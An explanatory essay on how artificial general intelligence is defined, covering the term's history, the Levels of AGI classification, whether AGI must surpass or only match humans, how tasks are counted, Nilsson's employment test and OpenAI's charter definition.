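# What counts as artificial general intelligence: exceeding humans at everything, or moving fluidly between tasks

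## The term and the questions a definition has to answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle the wide range of mental work people do, whereas an ordinary program handles only a small part of it. The field has not agreed on a more precise definition. Some people reserve the term for a machine that exceeds humans at everything. Others apply it to any system that moves fluidly between kinds of task, even if it does many of them badly. Many definitions fall somewhere between these two, or add a requirement about learning or self-improvement.

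Two people who know the technology well can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported one such disagreement in September 2026, after OpenAI suggested that its new model might qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI had arrived years earlier with the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text), because users could ask them for an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas is considering the range of tasks a system can do, while Bach is considering how much data it needed to learn them.

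Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can also differ because people define it differently. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says that when he questions people whose dates for AGI differ from his, he often finds that they are using a different definition. Sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen.

### Where the term came from

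The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud asked how the balance between armed states would change once factories and armies could run without people. By advanced AGI he meant machines that "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in nearly any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle.

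Gubrud worded his definition this way because he was concerned with machines replacing people. He argued that people get tired, make mistakes and object to senseless wars, and that each takes about twenty years to educate, while a manufacturer could copy a thinking machine as fast as it could build the hardware. He concluded that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability.

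AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper, and the term was coined again as the title of a book. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for something better, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The collection was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), and Goertzel heard about Gubrud only some years after choosing the term.

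The word "general" was a criticism of the rest of AI research, which had started out with the goal of building thinking machines. According to Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the ambitious early projects failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to special-purpose solutions for particular domains. One of those early projects, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing, and Pennachin and Goertzel denied that such puzzles were general problems at all in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2006 book.

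By then, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote, the vast majority of the field was building narrow AI, a term Goertzel (2007) believes he picked up from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. A narrow AI system is built for one clearly bounded task or a small set of them, however well it performs. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still narrow. Pennachin and Goertzel accepted such programs as products but objected to the assumption behind much of the work, that solving the pieces of intelligence separately makes good progress towards the whole. In their view, the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated mind, so the pieces may not fit together afterwards.

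Legg intended AGI to be the name of a field of study. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine, which needs a definition in a way that a field does not. Legg now says that perhaps he should have defined it at the start. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he now defines AGI as a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically ...", and perhaps others.

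Companies adopted the term to describe their goal. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, quotes OpenAI's mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." In the version it quotes, Anthropic's mission refers to "transformative AI" instead. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek as companies that intend to build AGI.

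### Four more words

Morris and colleagues separate two things that the term AGI tends to combine. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. An assistant that can translate a letter, plan a holiday and explain a tax form is more general than a translation app, provided it does all three acceptably. Raising the standard can therefore reduce the assistant's generality even if the assistant hasn't changed.

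Performance level is how well a system does a task, usually given as a percentile among people who have the skill. A program at the 50th percentile for English essays writes at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English. Performance and generality vary independently. Musser gives the examples of the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

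A system's percentile depends on the reference group, which is the set of people it is compared with, such as typical adults, skilled adults or the best expert in each field. A program that translates Japanese clumsily would rank near the top of all adults in Britain, most of whom read no Japanese, but near the bottom of professional translators.

A cognitive task is one that needs no physical action beyond reading, writing, speaking or operating a computer. This includes drawing up a household budget but excludes unblocking a sink.

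### Five questions

Anyone who defines AGI takes a position on five questions, even those the definition doesn't mention. Morris and colleagues ask two of them about Legg's definition, "what tasks?" and "which people?". The other three arise as soon as someone tries to apply a definition to a real machine.

1. Which tasks count? Morris and colleagues restrict the list to cognitive tasks. They accept that a robot body would increase a system's generality but do not make it a condition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his tests, which does require a body, and OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work.
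2. How many of them must the system manage? Morris and colleagues say most. Legg is stricter: one failure at something people can typically do is enough to disqualify a machine. He also concedes that no complete list of human tasks will ever exist, so in practice he would declare success when people who are trying hard to find such a failure cannot.
3. Compared with whom? Legg chose the typical person by elimination. With a lower bar, a machine could pass while failing at things we expect of people, and with a much higher one, a lot of people would fail the test themselves.
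4. How well? This includes reliability as well as peak performance. Morris and colleagues refuse to credit a model with a skill such as coding or mathematics if its answers are not dependably correct, however many subjects it will attempt.
5. Must the system already do the tasks, or be able to learn them? Employers face the same choice between a candidate who knows the job and one who would pick it up. Wang and Goertzel took the second option in 2007, in a passage that Wang's introduction quotes: an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

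The third question depends on why people should be the yardstick at all. In his doctoral research, Legg looked for a purely mathematical measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent performs across a huge space of computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But simplicity depends on the computer used to describe the environments, and no computer is the uniquely correct choice. Choosing a different one changes the weights, and therefore the measure of intelligence. Legg told Patel that since somebody has to make this choice, it is natural to make it by reference to human intelligence in a human-like environment, which we know to be possible and powerful. I think this is the best available reason for the human yardstick, though it makes the yardstick a convention.

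Some people add a sixth requirement, that the system be able to improve itself. Gubrud left this out of his definition. He thought human-level machines would likely help engineer their own improvement, perhaps explosively, but he treated this as a possible consequence of AGI.

Three short definitions illustrate these questions. The first is Legg's. The second, which Morris and colleagues quote from Murray Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity*, is AI that can learn "as broad a range of tasks as a human" rather than being built for particular ones. The third is METR's working definition, AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert would, including complex projects that take months.

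| | Legg | Shanahan | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Cognitive tasks | Any, physical ones included | Non-physical work |
| How many? | All that people can typically do | As broad a range as a human's | The vast majority |
| Compared with whom? | The typical person | "A human", no further detail | Experts |
| How well? | At least typical performance | No standard | Expert level |
| Do or learn? | Do, with learning among the tasks | Learn | Do |
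| Improve itself? | No | No | No |

A machine that performs like an ordinary adult on every cognitive task, and never better, is AGI by Legg's definition but falls well short of METR's. A second machine does nearly all office work as well as a specialist but cannot count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. METR's definition includes it, while Legg's excludes it because almost anybody can count lines. A third machine starts out knowing no trade but can learn any trade a person could. It meets Shanahan's definition from the first day, but it doesn't meet METR's until it has learned enough trades to do the work.

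The table also shows gaps in the definitions. Shanahan specifies the breadth of the tasks but not how well the machine must do them, so read literally, his definition would include a machine that learned everything and did it all poorly. Nobody would want that result, so readers who apply the definition will supply their own standard without saying so. METR's verb "automates" leaves open whether the machine must be doing the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues argue that definitions should generally require only the ability, because law, cost or public unease can keep a capable system out of use for reasons outside the system itself.

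### What a system does and how it works

All three definitions concern results, and none requires that the machine be conscious or think as people do. Morris and colleagues found the same emphasis in most of the nine definitions they examined, and they recommend as a principle that AGI be defined by capabilities rather than by the processes that produce them.

The best-known alternative term is "strong AI". In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the more modest view that the computer is a tool for studying minds. To argue against strong AI, he imagined himself in a room, following a program for answering messages in Chinese. His answers convince people outside that he speaks Chinese, but he understands none of it.

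A definition of AGI that required strong AI would be unusable for now, because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. It would also be irrelevant to most of the purposes people have in mind. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that his systems did not have to be "conscious", or modelled on the brain, so long as they could replace human brains at work. His demand for brain-like complexity fits badly with this, and Morris and colleagues criticise it because today's models succeed without learning in a human-like way. Goertzel avoided the phrase "strong AI" partly because Searle had already given it a meaning, and partly because it seemed needlessly insulting to call Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, "weak".

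Wang notes that the most popular results-based definition of AGI, a system that can solve every problem humans can solve, has been criticised as human-centred and as behaviouristic, meaning that it considers only outward performance. Bach's complaint about models that must read the whole internet also sounds like an objection to judging by results, since it concerns how a system acquired its abilities. But a tester could examine much of that complaint through results, by giving a machine and a person the same small amount of experience with something new and comparing what each can do afterwards.

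## Matching humans or surpassing them

Most definitions of AGI are based on a machine's results, which leaves open how good those results have to be. A tester could ask whether a machine translates as well as an ordinary adult, as well as a professional translator, or better than anyone alive. People who say AGI must exceed humans and people who say it need only match them often agree on the tasks but disagree on the level of performance required.

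### The Levels of AGI matrix

In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed a classification, "Levels of AGI", which they revised in September 2025. The classification is a table whose columns separate narrow systems from general ones, where "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are five levels of performance, plus a level 0 for things that are not AI. The examples are theirs and date from September 2023.

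| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No threshold | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service in which people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
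| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues expect "most" to mean a very high share, but below 100 percent. A system that plays chess better than anyone and does nearly everything else as well as a median professional is therefore a Competent AGI.

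The calculator is at level 0 even though it multiplies better than any person, because Morris and colleagues don't count it as AI. AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is at the top of the narrow column because it does this one task better than the world's best scientists. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is near the bottom of the general column, with an overall rating of Emerging, because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right.

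Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In Morris and colleagues' classification, it ranks highest in both generality and performance. They add that such a system might do things no person can, such as communicating with animals.

The revised paper kept its 2023 placements, so they are now a historical record, and the empty cells in the general column are not evidence about the models of 2026. Mathematics was one of the weaknesses that held ChatGPT at the Emerging level. By contrast, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg also co-wrote, lists among AI's achievements a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

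The rows have remained more useful than the examples because they show where people's definitions differ. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at Emerging. They match Legg's and Shanahan's definitions to Competent, and OpenAI's "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" to Exceptional. OpenAI's wording doesn't by itself require the Exceptional level, since a machine at the 60th percentile of translators outperforms most translators.

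### Why AGI might have to surpass people

An argument for the higher standard can start from the way people divide up their work:

1. AGI should be able to do the whole range of cognitive work that people do, including the specialist parts.
2. In each field, the right comparison is with people who have trained in that field.
3. No person has trained in more than a few fields.
4. A machine that can hold its own against trained people in nearly every field therefore has a range that no person has.

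If AGI must match specialists in every field, it must surpass every individual human, at least in breadth. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, supports the comparison with specialists by pointing out that employers hire them for most jobs rather than picking people at random, so beating a random person at tax law isn't very interesting.

Definitions based on automation tend to require that a machine be better, cheaper or faster than a human worker, because an employer gains little by switching to a machine that does the same work equally well at the same cost. OpenAI's charter uses the word "outperform", though a machine that was only cheaper could also displace people.

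Genewein and colleagues predict that by the time a system reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks, it will be far above that on many of them, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. This prediction about the first AGI doesn't make superhuman ability a condition of being AGI, since a machine with no superhuman abilities could meet the same definition.

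The first premise is the weakest. Legg's definition covers the cognitive things that people can *typically* do, and people can't typically draft a merger agreement or read an MRI scan. Anyone who accepts his range of tasks can reject the conclusion without disputing the rest of the argument.

### Why this might confuse AGI with superintelligence

The simplest argument against requiring artificial general intelligence to surpass humans is that ordinary adults are our standard example of general intelligence. If general intelligence required surpassing ordinary adults, hardly anyone would have it. The same argument applies to any definition that demands more of a machine than we demand of people when we call them generally intelligent.

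Another argument against requiring AGI to exceed all humans at everything is that it would make the term redundant. "General" describes breadth, which varies independently of performance, and "superintelligence" already means a system that is both broad and better than everyone. If "AGI" meant the same thing, we would have no term for a machine that does most things about as well as people do.

Such a machine deserves a name because of what it might change. Todd argues that AI with a narrower range than ours remains a tool that makes its users more productive. A system that could do almost everything a person can might act independently, so building more of them would be like adding workers. On his account, the important change comes at around the human level, well before a machine exceeds everybody. Having separate terms for AGI and ASI also lets people ask how one might lead to the other.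 *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), for example, describes four pathways between them.

In September 2026, Musser reported that the two ideas seemed to have fused. Agüera y Arcas told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call ASI, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Goertzel said, "The human level is an arbitrary point." He and the other AGI pioneers fully expected machines to pass it, because they saw no reason to think humans were the pinnacle of intelligence.

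That expectation may help explain why people treat AGI and ASI as the same thing. If you believe that AGI will soon become ASI, the difference can seem like a detail of timing. But that belief is a forecast, and people who agree on what AGI is can still dispute it. Goertzel's remark is also a problem for both sides, because an arbitrary point is no better as a minimum for AGI than as a level AGI must exceed. Todd concedes that performance and generality are continuous and that any line is arbitrary, but he argues for drawing it at the human level because that is where AI changes from a tool to a worker.

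People who require AGI to surpass humans can answer the charge that they confuse it with superintelligence by setting a higher bar for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could beat every individual alive and still fall short of this. The charge is therefore fair against people who require AGI to be better than everyone at everything, but less fair against those who require it to beat individuals and reserve "superintelligence" for systems that beat whole organisations.

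Todd describes a different threshold, used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On nearly every cognitive task, an ASI must lead the best humans by twice as much as those humans lead the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on some open-ended scale and the best person scores 80, an ASI has to score 140. Percentiles can't express this margin, because they stop at the best human. By Morris and colleagues' definition, a system that was only slightly better than the best person in every field would be superintelligent, which fits poorly with the word "greatly".

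All these thresholds depend on which tools the humans can use. Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology and textbooks of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and would keep raising the threshold. In the extreme case, humans could match ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the task. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tools open and suggest that it may depend on the task. For example, they prefer to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since drivers now use them.

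### Three people and three machines

The phrase "matches humans in every category" can describe machines of very different ability, though it sounds like a modest standard. Suppose Amina is a translator, Boris a bookkeeper and Clara a programmer, and all three take the same tests in translation, bookkeeping and programming. The scores are invented.

| | Translation | Bookkeeping | Programming | Average |
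|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Boris | 45 | 95 | 40 | 60 |
| Clara | 50 | 45 | 85 | 60 |
| Machine at the mean on each task | 62 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Machine at the median on each task | 50 | 45 | 50 | 48 |
| Machine equal to the best person on each task | 90 | 95 | 85 | 90 |

The machine that scores the mean on every task has the same overall average as each of the three people. On each task, it beats two of them and loses to the specialist. Whether it is as good as a person depends on whether you need help with all the tasks or just the accounts.

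A machine that equals the best person at each task never beats the specialist. It translates as well as Amina and programs as well as Clara. But its average score is 90 and everyone else's is 60, so it surpasses every human overall.

The machine at the median does worse overall than all three people, even though it equals the middle person on every task. Each person excels at one task, but the median doesn't reflect that strength because the other two don't share it. A machine could therefore be "human-level" at every task and still be a poor substitute for anyone in the group.

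Morris and colleagues avoid this last result by comparing a system only with people who have the relevant skill. Suppose there are many translators, bookkeepers and programmers instead of one of each, and the median professional scores 80 in their own field. A machine that scores 80 on all three tests does worse than about half the professionals in each field, including Amina at translation, Boris at bookkeeping and Clara at programming. But its average across the three tests is well above theirs, and none of them could do the other two jobs to a professional standard.

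A system that matched the median skilled adult in most of law, accountancy, physics, teaching and a few hundred other fields would be broader than any person who has ever lived. This is only level 2 of the matrix, the level that Morris and colleagues consider the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. So even a definition that seems to describe an average worker requires a range of skills that no worker has.

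The result depends on the list of tasks. If the list contains only things that almost every adult can do, such as following written directions or planning a bus journey, nearly everyone belongs to the skilled group, and a machine at that group's median is only as capable as an ordinary adult. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, at the human median on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Competent AGI. But Competent AGI requires the median of *skilled* adults, and in the example the two medians are 48 and 80.

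### Whether human-level AI would be superhuman at once

Some people think it hardly matters whether AGI is defined as matching humans or surpassing them, because a machine that equalled a person would surpass people immediately. Software is fast, and anyone with enough computers can copy it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes an argument from speed. Microprocessors operate about a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and AI tends to outcompete people at a task soon after reaching the human level. The ratio is a poor guide to how fast a machine thinks, because a language model can need billions of operations to produce a single word, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books within seconds, and that more computing power can also speed up their reasoning.

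It is less clear that doing the same work faster counts as surpassing people. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model did only things he could do himself, but did them faster, which let him get more done. Astra would beat Goertzel on a test of those tasks with a one-hour limit, but they would tie if there were no limit. Most definitions of AGI don't mention a time limit, so we can't use them to choose between these tests.

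Speed can improve quality when attempts are easy to check. A fast programmer of middling talent can write fifty versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and keep the best. Speed helps a middling novelist less, because choosing the best of fifty middling novels takes a good editor.

Copying adds more than speed does. Gubrud had already contrasted copying a system with the twenty years needed to educate a person. The copies can also include everything the system has learned in use, and its owner can start or stop them as needed. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 calculates in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), its account of Genewein and colleagues' report, that a thousand instances multiplying tenfold each year would become a hundred million in five years.

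*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies the argument to an AI that has learned only by imitating people. Such a system might surpass human capabilities just by copying itself, because millions of copies could exchange information at high bandwidth, while people are limited to speech and writing. According to the paper, imitation probably wouldn't limit even a single copy to the human level, because developers train these systems on almost all written text, not on one person's behaviour. In terms of the earlier example, a machine that learned translation from Amina, bookkeeping from Boris and programming from Clara could become the machine that averages 90.

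None of this shows that the change would happen at once. Every copy needs a computer to run on, and the first human-level system might be very expensive to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the first human-level system cost $1 billion to run, its owner might wait years to run many copies, but if it were as cheap as a chatbot, many copies could be running the same day. Genewein and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, and that companies may use a large part of their computing power for research instead of running copies.

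Copies also have the same gaps in their abilities. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, another Chinese summary of the report, co-author Alexander Lerchner argues that today's AI is good at recombining existing human concepts but lacks a mechanism for discovering entirely new ones. A modern model trained only on the science known before Newton would struggle to arrive at general relativity, even with vast amounts of data. If he is right, a million copies of that model would struggle as well. They would also still need experiments, and a million digital biologists have to wait for a bacterial culture to grow. These limits might lie far above the human level, but they are reasons to doubt that adding copies always adds ability.

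Comparing a crowd of machines with one person is also somewhat unfair, because a crowd of people surpasses one person too. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can build things that none of its employees could build alone. Genewein and colleagues measure ASI against large groups of experts partly to avoid this problem. By their standard, a single machine at the level of one person falls far short of ASI. A very large and well-coordinated collection of such machines might qualify, and they treat this as one possible route to ASI.

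The question of what counts as one system also affects what "AGI" means. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that are collectively more capable than any one model. They published this a week after the article in which Agüera y Arcas said that AGI had come with the first language models. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "AGI" means something different in each.

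People who require AGI only to match humans can accept nearly all of the argument from speed and copying. The first such machine will probably be superhuman at many tasks, and enough copies of it might outperform large organisations, but these can be likely consequences of building AGI without being part of its definition. People who want AGI to surpass humans can accept that one copy, working at an ordinary person's pace and standard, would already be general. They can still object that "human-level" is a misleading description of what its owner would have, because the owner could copy the machine a million times, which is impossible with an employee.

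The two sides disagree about whether a machine has to master the specialist work that people divide among themselves or only what a typical person can do. They would still disagree even if they agreed to specify whether they are comparing one copy of the machine or many, whether there is a time limit, and what tools the humans can use.

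## All tasks, most tasks or the tasks that pay

Whether a definition compares machines with typical adults or with specialists, it has to state how many of their tasks a machine must manage. A tester needs different evidence for "all", "almost all" and "most".

The claim that a machine can do all the cognitive tasks a typical adult can do is false if the machine can't tell which of two people in a photograph is taller. The claim that it can do most of those tasks can still be true after many such failures. To refute this weaker claim, a critic has to show that the machine fails at half the tasks or more, which requires knowing how many tasks there are. "Almost all" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a number. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers carried out in 2019, uses a threshold of more than 90 percent.

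Morris and colleagues do not set the required share of tasks at 100 percent, because broad but imperfect abilities would still have large effects, and because we count people as generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven too. They expect the share to be very high but leave the exact figure to future research.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Morris and colleagues sound stricter. They write that to show a system isn't AGI at a given level, a tester simply has to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Read literally, this requires the system to do all the tasks people typically can. A pass mark below 100 percent fits this test only if the failures have to be numerous or important. Morris and colleagues also treat a few abilities as prerequisites, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, so their standard resembles an exam with a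 high pass mark and some compulsory questions.

### How big is one task?

Nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do, so Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", a test to which people keep adding tasks. They expect that once a system passes the great majority of these tasks, including new ones, its remaining failures will be too specialised to matter in practice.

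Even a short, fixed list has a problem, because there is no standard unit for counting tasks. Organising a conference is one task to the person who asks for it and dozens to the person who does it. Suppose an events office lists ten tasks and a machine can do six of them, including answering enquiries but not negotiating with venues. If someone then replaces one entry with ten more detailed ones, the machine's score could become 15 out of 19 if the entry was answering enquiries, or 6 out of 19 if it was negotiating with venues.

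| The office's list | Tasks the machine can do | Tasks on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Negotiating split into ten tasks, all beyond the machine | 6 | 19 | 32% |
| Answering enquiries split into ten tasks, all within its ability | 15 | 19 | 79% |

The same machine can do most of the tasks on the first and third lists but fewer than a third of those on the second, even though none of the lists is wrong.

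Dividing a task can also hide a weakness. If a machine gets each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes all ten without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. Scoring each step separately would give ten high scores, even though the score for the whole project would be mediocre. This is a good reason for METR to include months-long projects in its definition. A definition that requires all tasks can be applied without counting them, but a tester who checks only the steps could still miss the failure.

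One remedy is to use an existing list. The 2019 survey pointed its respondents to O\*NET, a widely used database of the tasks that current occupations require. It contains roughly 20,000 tasks, so a machine could fail almost 2,000 and still pass the survey's 90 percent threshold. O\*NET lets people agree on a count, but its compilers divided work into tasks to describe jobs, and a different division would have served that purpose too.

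Another remedy is to weight the tasks, for example by working hours. If a negotiation is split into ten parts, they take as long together as the whole did, so its share of the total doesn't change. Someone still has to choose the weights, much as Legg found that his mathematical measure of intelligence depended on an arbitrary choice of computer.

### Degrees of generality

A definition could also avoid a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and propose five levels, plus a level zero for systems that can't do any task. They rated four systems, all now old.

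| Level | What the system can do | Systems they placed there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
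| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to forecast what a system might do to the world, and a yes-or-no category leaves out information that would help. The failures of a highly specialised system will probably stay within its field, whereas those of a general one may spread across many. The scale also gives "most" and "all" separate levels, so people who disagree about whether AGI begins at G.4 or G.5 can still agree on a particular system's level.

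The counting problem returns at G.4, however, because whether a system covers a "majority" of domains depends on whether medicine counts as one domain or fifty. The levels are also broad enough that ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Claude could use a browser and carry out longer sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those differences on separate scales for a system's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its effect on its surroundings.

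### Nilsson's employment test

Jobs are a ready-made list of tasks that people value enough to pay for. In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

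The Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* includes Nilsson's sample of jobs, among them paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. According to Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), the full list had more than 1,500 entries. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered, "After all, humans do all of those things."

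MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, concedes in its essay *What is AGI?* (2013) that giving machines a vocational exam for each job would be a bit unfair, since no individual does every job. But the essay adds that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and that an AGI should be able to train itself much faster. This reply justifies the long list of exams by what a machine could learn, which is a different requirement from already knowing the jobs.

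A collection of 1,500 specialised programs, one for each job, would also get full marks, but Nilsson didn't want to reach the goal that way. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage in which he argues for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. He also claims there that human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". That makes the ability to do most paid tasks necessary for human-level AI, but not necessarily sufficient.

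Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal for practical reasons. They thought general intelligence varied too much among humans for anyone to develop a comprehensive, detailed measure of it.

### The OpenAI charter

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". People still judge the company's progress by this definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that it probably marked the beginning of AGI, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the charter to explain what the company had been aiming for. About four months earlier, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) had repeated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but didn't define AGI.

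The first of the charter's three conditions is autonomy. The charter doesn't specify how much autonomy "highly" requires, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives some idea of the options. At their intermediate level, a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At their high level, it does everything itself in certain circumstances and works under human oversight in others. A system that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to settle the important clauses reaches only the intermediate level.

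It matters whether the lawyer is there because the system needs help or because the law firm prefers to check its work. Morris and colleagues keep autonomy separate from ability because the people who deploy a system decide how much freedom it gets. The charter's condition makes more sense as a test of whether the system *could* work alone. If it required the system to actually work alone, a cautious owner could stop a system from being AGI by supervising it.

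The second condition is that the systems outperform humans. The charter doesn't say which humans, or whether one system has to do all the work. "Systems" could refer to a large collection of narrow programs, each better than people at a single job. Using the word "general" to rule this out would make the definition circular, because that is the word it is supposed to explain.

The third condition, "most economically valuable work", has an advantage over counting tasks because the total value stays the same however the work is divided. A £1,000 job split into ten parts is still worth £1,000. Morris and colleagues also count economic value as a strength of the definition because it offers a possible measure.

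But "most" could still be measured by jobs or by wages. Imagine an economy of 60 carers who earn £25,000 each and 40 programmers who earn £75,000 each. A machine that outperforms every programmer and none of the carers can do 40 percent of the jobs, which account for 67 percent of the wages. It meets the charter's third condition only if "most" is measured by wages.

### Unpaid work, physical work and work that disappears

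Morris and colleagues object that economic value may not capture all of intelligence. Creativity and emotional intelligence, for example, may have no well-defined price. They acknowledge that prices may reflect these abilities indirectly, but doubt that this covers everything. Creative people write books that sell, for instance, and emotional intelligence may help someone run a company.

The objection is strongest where the same ability is sometimes paid and sometimes not. A childminder's work counts towards the total and a parent's doesn't, although they do much the same things. But this overlap also suggests a reply. If paid jobs call for most of the abilities people use in unpaid life, a machine that can do nearly all of those jobs will probably have the others too. Paid work would then be a good sample of what intelligence can do, even though it is a poor definition of intelligence. The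 reply is weaker if the machine only has to do most of the work by value, because a few lucrative professions could account for much of the total.

A second difficulty is that much paid work is physical. The charter doesn't exclude such work, but Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. Nilsson plainly meant to include it, since at least eight of the 22 jobs in his sample are mainly manual, including dishwasher and small engine repairer. A machine that works only through a computer could therefore do at most 14 of the 22, or 64 percent. That might count as "most" but falls far short of "almost all", so whether AGI needs a body can depend on which of these a definition requires.

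Restricting the list to office jobs doesn't fully solve this. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* found that tasks within occupations often involve physical work in unstructured places. For example, a library assistant answers questions and also reshelves books.

People who want to require physical ability can argue that dealing with an unfamiliar place is one of the clearest displays of general intelligence. In the "coffee test", which MIRI describes, a robot has to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine and the coffee and discovering what the buttons do. Leaving out such tasks would also make AGI easier to reach, because machines have been weak at them.

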